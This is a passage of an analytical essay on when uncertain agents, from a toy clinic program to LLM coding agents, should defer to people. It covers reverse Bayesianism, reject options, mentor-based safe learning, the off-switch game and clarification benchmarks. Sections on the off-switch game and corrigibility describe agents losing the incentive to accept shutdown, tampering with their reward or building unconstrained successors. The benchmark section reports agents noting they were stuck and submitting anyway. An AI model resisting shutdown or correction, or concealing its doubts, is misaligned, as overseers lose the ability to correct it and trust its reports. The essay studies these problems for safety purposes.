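For example, a colleague may mention disease C because the mosquitoes that carry it are unusually common this year. If the same mosquitoes carry A, the clinic should now consider A more probable than B. Similarly, the tenant may hear that the landlord might sell. A landlord who needs money may also be more likely to raise the rent, so the tenant has reason to change the ratio between the probabilities of a higher rent and the present one.

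Defenders of the rule can reply that two things happen at once in these cases and the agent should deal with them separately. The clinic first adds C and keeps the ratio of A to B at one to one. It then applies Bayes' rule to the news about the mosquitoes. If the news is twice as probable given A as given B, the ratio becomes two to one. This is a good reply when the agent can separate the news from the new hypothesis.

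Reverse Bayesianism is harder to apply when the new hypothesis changes the meaning of old evidence. Suppose a clinic put diseases A and B at 0.5 each because its records showed equal numbers of patients with each. Then it hears about disease D, which gives the same test results as A, and realises that some of the patients recorded as having A must have had D. If 4% of all patients have D, the probabilities should be 0.46 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.04 for D. Reverse Bayesianism instead gives 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, because it keeps A and B equally likely.

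The example also shows that the rule depends on how the agent describes its hypotheses. Before the clinic knew about D, it treated "has A" and "has a disease that usually shows only on test 1" as the same hypothesis, with a probability of 0.5. Now the two mean different things, and their probabilities can't both keep their old ratio to B's. This has a clear answer in Dietrich's framework, because an observer who knows the full set of states can say whether the clinic's old state included D, though the clinic itself never had to decide.

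We can fix the rule by applying it earlier. The clinic goes back to the beliefs it had before it looked at its records, adds D to the list, and then works through the records again with all three diseases in mind. The ratios stay fixed only when D is added. This gives sensible results, but only if the clinic still has the original records and not just the diagnoses. Innes and colleagues' agent couldn't do this, because it throws away its past trials when it learns a new term and keeps only the probabilities they led to.

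Pettigrew is more sceptical. He argues that the usual arguments for Bayes' rule constrain how we respond to new possibilities much less than how we respond to new evidence. This seems right, given the examples above. Keeping the ratios seems a sensible default when a new hypothesis gives us no information about the old ones, but not a law like Bayes' rule.

### The probability of "something else"

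An agent could set some probability aside in advance to avoid taking it from its old hypotheses later. Suppose the clinic starts with 0.475 for A, 0.475 for B and 0.05 for the catch-all hypothesis that the patient has something else. When it learns about C, it can split the catch-all state in two, giving 0.02 to C and keeping 0.03 for the remaining possibilities. The probabilities of A and B stay the same.

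The catch-all's likelihood is an average over all the unlisted diseases, weighted by how common they are, so the clinic can't calculate it without listing them. The builders of MUNIN had the same problem.

Its value can make a large difference. If the catch-all starts at 2%, its probability after two positive tests depends on the likelihood as follows:

| Probability of two positive tests given "something else" | Posterior of "something else" |
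|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 28% |
| 1 | 30% |

Some questions don't depend on the catch-all's likelihood. It doesn't affect the ratio of A to B, or any other comparison between two listed models, which is why Laskey's search doesn't need a catch-all. For other questions, a rough figure is enough. By the earlier estimate, the clinic should expand its model if the catch-all's posterior is above about 7%. With a prior of 2%, this happens whenever the likelihood is above about 0.17, so the clinic would make the same decision at 0.25 as at 0.9.

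The table also gives an upper limit on the probability of the catch-all, because no likelihood can be greater than one. The limit is 30% after two positive tests and about 4% if only test 1 is positive. Such limits are useful with two tests but not with thirty, because any particular combination of thirty results is so improbable under A and B that the limit will be close to 100%.

### Reserving probability for what nobody has seen

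The clinic still needs a reason to start the catch-all at 2%, and its own history of discoveries may provide one.

Huttegger's *Large Worlds* (2017) looks at learning when the learner doesn't know the basic parts of its environment. It begins with a passage by Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's famous essay. Price imagines a person just brought into the world who sees the sun go down and has no idea whether it will come back. Most theories of learning don't apply to this person because they assume the learner knows at least its possible actions and their outcomes. Huttegger therefore turns to learning methods that remain open to new concepts.

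Schipper studies rules of this kind for an agent that meets one object after another. The agent can't assign a probability to meeting a platypus if it has never heard of one, but it can assign a probability to the next object's being new. One family of rules has two parameters, α and θ. After T observations of k different kinds of object,

probability that the next object is new = (αk + θ) ÷ (T + θ)

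probability of a known kind seen n times = (n − α) ÷ (T + θ)

Here α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α. A larger θ makes something new more probable at the start, and a larger α makes each past discovery raise the probability of further ones by more. Setting α = 0 and θ = 1 gives a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. The chance of something new is then one in two after the first observation and one in a hundred after 99.

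Suppose the clinic has seen 50 patients with A and 49 with B, and uses α = 0.5 and θ = 1. The chance that the next patient has a new disease is (0.5 × 2 + 1) ÷ 100, or 2%. A has a probability of 49.5% and B 48.5%. If the next patient has a new disease, the chance that the following patient has another new one rises to 2.5 ÷ 101, or about 2.5%. Under De Morgan's rule, it would have fallen slightly, from 1/100 to 1/101.

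The ratio of A to B is 49.5 to 48.5 both before and after the discovery, so this family of rules satisfies reverse Bayesianism. Schipper shows that some rules for predicting novelty, such as one Theo Kuipers proposed in 1973, do not.

Schipper also describes which preferences correspond to these rules, so that an observer can work out α and θ from an agent's bets, much as Savage did with Jones. Suppose an agent considers 75 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the second object is of a new kind. If the first two objects are of the same kind, it considers 50 cents fair for a similar ticket on the third. Only α = 0.5 and θ = 1 fit both prices.

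These rules can supply a prior for the catch-all but not its likelihood, because they give the chance of a new disease without predicting its test results. They also assume that the agent can recognise a new kind of object. The clinic's program records every patient with C as having A or B, so after 1,000 patients, about 20 of whom had C, it would still count only two diseases. The formula would then put the chance of a new disease at 2 ÷ 1,001, or 0.2%, a tenth of the true share of patients with C.

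## When to hand the question to a person

A specialist who has treated disease C could tell the clinic's program in a minute about something it may never discover from its own records. But a specialist's time is expensive and specialists make mistakes, so the program needs a way to decide when to ask and what to ask for. It can make three kinds of request:

- A *clarification question* asks for a fact that the model already has a place for, such as whether the patient takes steroids. The program then decides.
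- A *request for hypotheses* asks what the model leaves out, such as which other diseases make both tests positive. The program adds the answer to its model and then decides.
- *Deferral* passes on the decision itself. The specialist chooses the treatment.

The program can use its working model to calculate the value of a clarification question, because the model lists the possible answers, but it can't do this for a request for hypotheses. Deferring to the specialist can help even if the program never learns what the specialist knew, but the program has to defer again with the next patient, whereas a new hypothesis stays in the model.

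### The reject option

The idea that a classifier may decline to answer goes back to C.-K. Chow in 1957, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and c for passing the case on. If the most probable answer has probability p, the expected loss from giving it is 1 − p. The classifier should therefore pass the case on when p is below 1 − c.

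*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works this out for two classes. With c = 0.2, the classifier answers if either class has a probability above 0.8, and otherwise passes the case on. It doesn't need exact probabilities, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

Chow's rule charges a fixed price for passing a case on, however good the person who receives it. Research on *learning to defer* also counts that person's mistakes. In the version that Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, describe, a system that defers pays a fee and also suffers a loss if the person is wrong. It should hand a case over when

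the program's expected loss > the person's expected loss + the price of asking

Sometimes the limit is the person's time rather than a fee. Pugnana and colleagues mention emergency doctors, who are busy and often interrupted. If such a doctor can help with only a fixed share of cases, the best policy is to rank the cases by how much the doctor's help would reduce expected loss and ask about those at the top.

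### Why the most uncertain case may be the wrong one to hand over

Both versions of the rule depend on the difference that the person makes. In a constructed example, a mistake costs 10 and asking costs 1:

| Patient | Program is right | Specialist is right | Loss avoided by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 55% | 0.5 |
| Y | 80% | 99% | 1.9 |

The program is much less certain about X, but only Y is worth asking about. X's case is hard for everybody.

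Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, similarly argue that when a language model carries out a long task, the key question is whether stepping in now would change the outcome, not how likely the agent is to fail.

An overall accuracy figure can also hide what a person is good at. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, simulated ten experts who sorted pictures into ten classes. Each expert was always right about eight of the classes and always wrong about the other two, so all ten had about 80% accuracy but failed on different pictures. A system that learns each expert's strengths from a few past decisions can send each one only the cases they are good at. Real people's mistakes are less regular, so a clinic would probably need more examples of each specialist's work.

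In other cases, neither the machine nor the person should decide alone. Pugnana and colleagues imagine a patient who belongs to one of four equally likely classes, determined by two yes-or-no facts. The machine gets one fact from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor learns the other by talking to the patient. Each can narrow the four classes to two, so each is right half the time. Deferral doesn't improve on this, because no rule that uses the vital signs to choose who decides can do better. But if the doctor supplies the second fact in answer to a clarification question, the machine can identify the class every time.

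### The patient with two positive tests

Suppose the clinic can consult a specialist who charges 5 and is right 90% of the time, whichever disease the patient has. After two positive tests, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28. A mistake causes a loss of 10 if the patient has A or B and 100 if the patient has C, so the average loss from a mistake is 0.72 × 10 + 0.28 × 100, or about 35. The specialist is wrong 10% of the time, so the expected loss from the treatment is about 3.5.

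| Move | Expected loss from treatment | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin between A and B | 31.5 | 0 | 31.5 |
| Ask the specialist to decide | 3.5 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Add C to the model and treat for C | 7.2 | price of expansion | 7.2 + price of expansion |

Asking the specialist is better than expanding the model when expansion costs more than about 1.3. If running the larger model costs 2, as in the earlier calculation, the program should ask, provided the specialist is right at least 88% of the time.

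A good specialist also makes expanding the model less urgent. If adding C permanently costs 500, a clinic that would otherwise act on its working model recovers the cost after about 320 patients. A clinic that would otherwise consult the specialist saves only 1.3 on each patient with two positive tests, so it needs about 6,000 patients to recover the same cost.

### Why the program would not ask

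All these figures come from the larger model. In the working model, either treatment has an expected loss of 5. A specialist who is wrong one time in ten would reduce this to 1 but charge 5, for a total of 6. The program therefore tosses its coin and passes up a saving of 23. Even if the specialist never made a mistake, the advice would be worth exactly its price in the working model.

If the specialist charged 3 instead, the program would ask, but only because it can't tell A from B. It would ask just as readily about patients who test negative twice, who hardly ever have C. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *ambiguity rejection*, where a classifier rejects a case because the known classes overlap there, from *novelty rejection*, where it rejects a case because the case is unlike its training data. The clinic's program mistakes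 a new disease for an ambiguous case of a known one.

If the program repeats both tests on a patient with C, it may become almost certain that the patient has A. Its calculated expected loss then falls to nearly zero, so it calculates almost no benefit from asking a person and doesn't ask. The decision to ask therefore can't depend only on the program's own confidence. An adequacy test, the clinic's records of past referrals, or a fixed rule can also trigger a request for help.

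After an alarm, it takes very little to justify asking. Let w be the probability that the patient has an unlisted disease as dangerous as C, and assume the specialist is as good at recognising it as at recognising A and B. The gain from asking is

[5 × (1 − w) + 100 × w] − [5 + 0.1 × (10 × (1 − w) + 100 × w)] = 86w − 1

This is positive when w is above about 1.2%. Expanding the model, with 2 deducted from its value, was worthwhile only when w was above 7%, because it meant treating every such patient for C, whereas the specialist tries to work out which disease each patient has.

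An agent can also allow for errors in its estimate of what advice is worth. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an agent whose adviser is a language model rather than a person. If the estimate can be wrong by at most m, the agent asks only when the estimate minus m is at least the price. It then never buys advice worth less than its price, and any worthwhile question it misses would have gained it less than 2m after subtracting the price.

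This protects the budget rather than the patient. Before the fee, the specialist's help is worth 4 in the clinic's working model, but its true value is 28, so m would have to be at least 24. If avoiding disasters matters more than not bothering people, the agent should add the margin to its estimate instead, so that it never misses a worthwhile question and never wastes more than 2m on any question. With an estimate of 4 and a margin of 24, the program would ask. But it would need an outside source for the margin too, because the working model gives no sign of an error that large.

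### A pessimist with a mentor

A clinic can learn from a wrong treatment and do better with the next patient, but some mistakes can't be recovered from, so an agent can't learn to avoid them by trial and error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that an agent that learns only from its own attempts can't tell in advance whether a new action will turn out wonderfully or disastrously. Several theorists therefore give the agent a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that can choose an action when the agent asks.

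Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It has a prior over many models of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it

1. takes its most probable world-models, in order, until they cover a fixed share of the total probability, such as 99%
2. finds the policy with the best worst-case reward among those models
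3. draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world
4. lets the mentor act if the mentor's figure beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, as long as some program could recognise it within set limits on time and memory.

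The proof pairs the true world-model with a second model that makes the same predictions until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Before the event, no evidence can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If the agent considers a large enough share of its models, the second model is always among them. The worst-case reward for causing the event is then zero, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor act.

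For example, suppose the true model has a prior of 0.1 and the twin has a prior of 0.01. To keep the chance of causing the event below 1%, the theorem requires the agent to consider models that cover 99.99% of the probability.

In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks falls to zero. It can also do better, as in one example where the mentor flips a coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to favour the better one.

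These results require the true world to be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make the set of models large enough to include practically any world that a computer could simulate, but then no real computer could do the calculation. Cohen and Hutter also don't say how quickly the agent stops asking. The theorem covers only events without precedent. A clinic that has been treating patients with C for A for years has set the precedent, so this kind of pessimism wouldn't stop it.

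*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a simpler agent. True rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. Once it regularly gets good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose by trying anything new. It maximises expected reward in the ordinary way, and a mentor takes over whenever the expected reward falls to −1 or below. If p is the probability of getting −L forever, the expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1) × p, so the mentor takes over by the time p reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 2% when L = 99.

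Ebtekar and Cohen give a fixed upper limit on the expected number of safety handovers over this agent's whole life. The limit is about 6,800 if L is 99, the agent discounts future rewards by 10% per step and the true world has a prior of one in a thousand. The agent also hands over at random times to learn from the mentor, and most handovers are of this kind. With the schedule in Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem and the same discounting, the mentor is still in charge about a fifth of the time after a million steps and about 3% of the time after a billion.

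Their agent also can't be computed exactly. It avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve anything its mentors couldn't. It might also build a successor that lacks its constraints, which the mentors may be unable to stop.

### Asking about unfamiliar cases

Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid Bayesian calculation. In each round of their model, an action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent wants to maximise the product of these probabilities across rounds. A high average probability isn't enough, because an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor what to do.

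The paper first proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. For example, each case could be a number between 0 and 1, with that range divided into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't learn anything about the other sections from an answer about one. If it asks about too few sections, it has to guess in the others, and the small risks add up.

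The agent can do much better under two assumptions. First, the mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough that the agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. Second, copying the mentor's answer from one case to another must add risk at most proportional to the distance between the cases. The agent then follows a standard learning method, but asks whenever the current case is too far from every earlier case in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the risk each one adds. As the number of rounds grows, both the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which the agent asks fall to zero.

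*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent that also tries to get a high reward and whose actions permanently change its situation. The number of questions it asks over T rounds grows roughly as T<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup>, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a case. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. The agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but with realistic descriptions of its situation this could take far too long to be useful. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with past examples would help a great deal.

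The method also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a case is, which nobody has, and it assumes that the mentor's choice depends only on what the agent can observe. The clinic's specialist may treat two patients with the same test results differently after examining them, so the program can't safely copy the treatment from one to the other.

### The off-switch game

The agents described so far ask because they are unsure about the world. An agent may also be unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know its value, U, to a person. The robot can act at once, for a value of U, or switch itself off, for a value of 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

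If the person knows U and chooses well, the action goes ahead only when U is positive. Waiting is then never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The person's decision gives the robot information about U, so the robot has a reason to leave the off switch working.

In a hypothetical example, an action is worth 10 if it helps and −20 if it harms. The table shows how the robot's choice depends on the probability it assigns to harm.

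| Probability of harm | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate below which waiting is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | none |

A robot that thinks there is a 30% chance of harm should wait even for a fairly unreliable person. If it thinks the chance is 1%, it should wait only if the person is right more than 98% of the time. A robot that is certain of the benefit gains nothing by waiting for a perfect person, and loses by waiting for one who makes mistakes.

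Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. But the robot would reason the same way if it were certain only because its programmers forgot a possible harm. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives cases where errors in the programmed range of possible goals remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. The clinic's program has the same problem when an error in its model of the world gives it no reason to consult a specialist.

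Later work relaxes the assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) allow for imperfectly rational people and a utility penalty for messages. They still find that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

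*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate over whether it is desirable for such agents to stop deferring once they are confident. It is desirable if the confidence is justified, but an agent with a misspecified prior can't tell when it is. Making the agent more uncertain about everything is a poor remedy because too much uncertainty about the reward makes an agent perform badly, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes. Carey instead recommends systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly, so that safety doesn't depend on the entire prior being correct.

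### Questions that always go to a person

A fixed list of decisions that the agent may never make alone is a module of this kind. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a formal reason to keep such rules apart from the agent's ordinary goals. It proves that no single reward can guarantee that an agent maximising it will cooperate with shutdown and correction in all the problems the paper considers, including ones where the agent can tamper with its own reward. It proposes several rewards in strict order of priority. The safety rewards rule out certain actions before the agent considers its task, so the agent can't take those actions however much it expects to gain from the task.

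An agent has the most reason to refer a decision to a person when nobody can reverse the decision and the agent can't estimate its risk. Suppose a drug can cause the rare disaster from the earlier example, a loss of 100,000 with a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand. Referring every prescription to a specialist for a fee of 5 pays for itself if it prevents one such loss in 20,000 referrals. The clinic wastes at most 5 per prescription by referring them all, but it could lose an average of 100 per prescription if it assumes the risk is low and skips the referrals.

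But whoever writes the list can include only dangers they have thought of, so the list is a small world too. The pessimistic agents cover events that nobody has described, and the distance check covers cases unlike any the mentor has seen. A clinic would want some version of both safeguards as well as its list.

### What to show and what to do while waiting

A badly designed question can limit the specialist to the options in the working model. If the referral form offers only "treat for A" and "treat for B", the specialist can't choose the treatment for C. The off-switch game has a similar limit, since the person can only allow or stop what the robot proposes. A specialist who blocks the treatment for A may prevent a loss of 100, but the patient still needs the right treatment. The form should therefore let the specialist give an answer that isn't on the program's list.

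The form should also show the test results, because "A 50%, B 50%" alone looks like an ordinary close call. The specialist would learn more from reading that both tests are positive, and that this happens in fewer than 5% of patients with either disease. The program can also list the alternatives it has considered, so that the specialist doesn't waste time on them and can see what is missing. Pugnana and colleagues also allow for many kinds of answer, such as a further test result, a written report or how sure the doctor is, all of which could give the program more information than a choice of treatment.

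Most of the theory assumes that the mentor answers immediately. If each hour of delay adds a loss of 1 for the clinic's patient, asking is better than an expansion with a loss of 2 only if the answer arrives within about 40 minutes, and better than tossing a coin if it arrives within 23 hours. While it waits, the program can take steps that are easy to undo and useful whatever the answer, such as repeating test 2 with new equipment.

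The agent also needs a plan in case nobody answers. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no mentor, which can either follow a policy that works well in familiar cases or do nothing. It tries to learn only when it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic. This suits an agent that can safely do nothing, such as a program that approves payments. A sick patient may get worse without treatment, so the clinic would need a different fallback, such as sending the patient to a hospital.

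### When people fail too

The specialist may never have heard of disease C either. Suppose the specialist is right about 90% of patients with A or B but never recognises C. Asking then costs 5 + 0.7 + 27.9, or about 33.6, which is worse than tossing a coin. Asking is better than the coin if the specialist recognises C in more than about 8% of the patients who have it, but it is better than an expansion costing 2 only if the specialist recognises more than about 88%. So a person who also misses most cases of C can still be worth asking if the program has no better option. If the program can choose between people, it should prefer one whose experience differs from the data behind its model, even if that person is slightly less accurate overall.

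People also get tired, so unnecessary referrals can make a specialist less accurate. Of every 10,000 patients, about 650 test positive on both tests. An alarm that also goes off when both tests are negative sends the specialist about 1,100 patients and finds hardly any more cases of C. Each unnecessary referral costs the clinic 5, but the added mistakes on necessary referrals may cost it more. If the extra work reduces the specialist's accuracy from 90% to 80%, the total cost of asking about a patient with two positive tests rises from 8.5 to 12. Improving the alarm may therefore help more than finding a better specialist.

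Finally, a person may approve the program's proposals without checking them. Suppose the program proposes treating for A or B, and the specialist does this in a share s of cases. The total cost is then about 8.5 + 28s. Asking is still better than acting alone unless s is above 82%, but expanding the model at a cost of 2 is better than asking once s is above about 2.5%.

Cohen and Hutter point to a related risk in relying on a mentor to step in. We may trust a mentor not to cause a disaster, but the mentor may not recognise a series of actions that leads to one. Their agent instead lets the mentor choose the action, so the mentor only has to know a safe one. The clinic can likewise ask for the specialist's own diagnosis before showing the program's proposal. It can also mix in made-up cases with proposals it knows are wrong. The share of these that the specialist approves gives a rough upper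 limit on s.

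## How today's AI agents decide whether to ask

Many AI agents are now language models that work through a task in many steps, such as searching files, running code and reading the results. They ask for help when their training and instructions lead them to. They don't usually compare expected losses first, which the clinic's program would do.

An agent deciding whether to ask can go wrong in three ways. It may not notice that information is missing, it may notice and carry on anyway, or it may ask a question whose answer doesn't help. All three can produce the same wrong result, so we can't tell which one happened by checking only the result.

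### Whether an agent can tell that it is failing

Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents. They sort the methods by the source of the uncertainty, how a method estimates it, and the stage of the agent's work where it arises. The source matters for deciding whom to ask, because searching won't reveal what the user wants, and the user may not know a fact that the agent lacks.

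They also ran agents on two kinds of task and had them state, at every step, how likely they were to eventually succeed. They compared this forecast with two other signals, one that multiplies the agent's stated confidence in each action so far and one based only on the number of steps taken. The table shows how often each signal ranks a random step from a successful run above a random step from a failed one. Guessing would give 0.5.

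| Task and model | Stated chance of success | Product of confidences | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 Wikipedia questions, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| 512 runs of household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| 416 runs of household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On the simulated household tasks, the number of steps taken predicted failure better than the agent's own forecast of success did. Llama's forecasts even tended to be higher in the runs that failed. Which predictor worked better depended on the task and the model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the Wikipedia questions, the step count did not help predict failure, and the model's forecasts were better at separating success from failure, although they were too high at every stage.

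Forecasts also got worse as runs went on. On the household tasks, Qwen's forecasts were 12 percentage points too low on average in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. Most successful runs had finished by then, and the agent didn't lower its forecast enough to allow for this. Forecasts were too high late in the run for all four combinations of task and model. An average over all steps would partly hide the problem, so Lin and colleagues recommend reporting early and late steps separately.

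The household simulator includes a planner that computes how far the agent is from its goal, so the researchers could find the first mistake in each run. It came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models gave the mistaken action a confidence of about 85%. In about six in ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake. But only about one run in ten succeeded, because the agent had used up too many of its 50 steps.

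Lin and colleagues argue that handing over a task helps most before the agent commits to a course of action, because waiting may bring more evidence but the agent may take an irreversible action in the meantime. Their experiments don't test this claim, since the agents had nobody to hand over to. The study can show when an agent fails to notice a problem, but not when it fails to ask for help or asks a bad question.

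### When an answer still helps

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer depends on when the agent receives it during a task. They removed a piece of information from the instructions, prevented the agent from asking questions, and then supplied the information at a fixed point relative to the usual length of a fully informed run. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

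| When the information arrived | Goal, short tool-using tasks | Data source, short tool-using tasks | Goal, software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

In the tool-using tasks, learning the goal early was worth almost as much as knowing it from the start, and learning it late was worth nothing. This supports the argument for asking before committing. According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the halfway point is even worse than none. That isn't true of the software repairs, where even very late information about the goal raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. Each of these columns covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact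 shape of the decline is uncertain.

The researchers then gave three models a way to ask a simulated user questions and ran each model 100 times on a set of seven office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the runs where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average and Claude's came 50% of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal.

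This test shows which models ask and when, but not why a model doesn't ask. Gemini may have missed every gap, or noticed some and guessed. The test also provides little evidence about the quality of the questions. Claude asked less than GPT-5.2 and succeeded more often, 11% of the time compared with 3%, but the two models differ in many other ways, so better questions may not be the reason.

### Coding agents that ask or assume

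In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, after removing details from the issue descriptions. They compared a single agent, prompted to check for missing information at every turn, with a split system in which one agent looks for missing information while another edits the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the single agent solved 61.2% of the issues and the split system solved 69.4%. An agent with the complete descriptions solved 70.8%.

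The split system didn't achieve this by asking about everything. The article *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) gives percentages from a later revision of the paper, which correspond to these numbers of issues:

| What the split system did | Issues | Solved by an agent that could not ask | Solved by the split system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | 344 | 153 | 227 |
| Did not ask | 156 | 121 | 120 |

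All of the split system's gain came from issues where it asked. On the others, an agent that couldn't ask did just as well, so the system lost almost nothing by not asking. This is good evidence that it asked about the right issues. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the split system asked about 87% of the issues and asked almost three times as many questions per issue. It solved the same share, 69.4%, so many of its questions probably didn't help.

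The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the task, whereas the split system asked most of its in the early and middle stages. The single agent may have noticed gaps too late, or noticed them in time and put off asking, but the comparison doesn't show which.

Both systems had instructions to look for gaps, so their results don't show what an agent would do unprompted. The same is true of *ClarEval* (2026), whose prompt tells coding agents to ask when a task is ambiguous or lacks important details. It can show whether an agent's questions cover the missing information. *SWE-Clar* (2026) also instructs its agents to clarify important details. It scores what they learn from a simulated client separately from the software they then write, so good code can't make up for poor questions.

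### Separating silence from bad questions

A test can distinguish all three failures only if it records the agent's reasoning as well as its questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) provides 300 tasks for such a test, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each task has three to five *blockers*, which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information. For example, one query is for "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent can ask a simulated person questions, and it can hardly ever pass without doing so.

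In the table, the pass rates count a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Blockers it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
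| **Software engineering** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The pass rates understate how well the models ask, because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an independent 60% chance of finding each of four blockers will find all four only 13% of the time. With three independent attempts, it will succeed in at least one only 34% of the time.

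A language model then classified more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly didn't notice the gaps and acted confidently on false beliefs, and giving them someone to ask barely changed this. Claude often noticed them but carried on anyway. In one of the three broad categories of failure, 45% of Claude's failures were cases where it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer. On database queries, Gemini found many of the gaps but asked broad or badly aimed questions.

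These labels depend on another model's judgment, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between models. Companies have also released stronger models since. But better detection alone may not be enough, because the result for Claude shows that an agent can recognise a gap without acting on it.

*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method that might help with this. Just before writing code, the agent receives a message telling it to list each place where it concluded that it could handle a requirement differently from the instructions, and why. It isn't asked whether those choices were right. It then receives a second message telling it to check each one against the instructions.

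Agents also need to explore before they can know what information is missing. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude the database tasks without access to the databases, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss many gaps. But Gulati and colleagues found that some answers lose their value quickly, so delaying every question has a drawback too. Asking about the goal first and about details as they come up would be a reasonable compromise.

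Coding agents seem weakest on details. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares the work of three coding agents with a checklist of what they should establish before writing code. All three did best on the intent and scope of the task. Codex covered only 42% of the points about what the data mean. Claude Code identified 80% of the places that needed changing, but only 42% of the constraints and checks that the change had to satisfy. A low score could mean that the agent missed a point or noticed it and ignored it.

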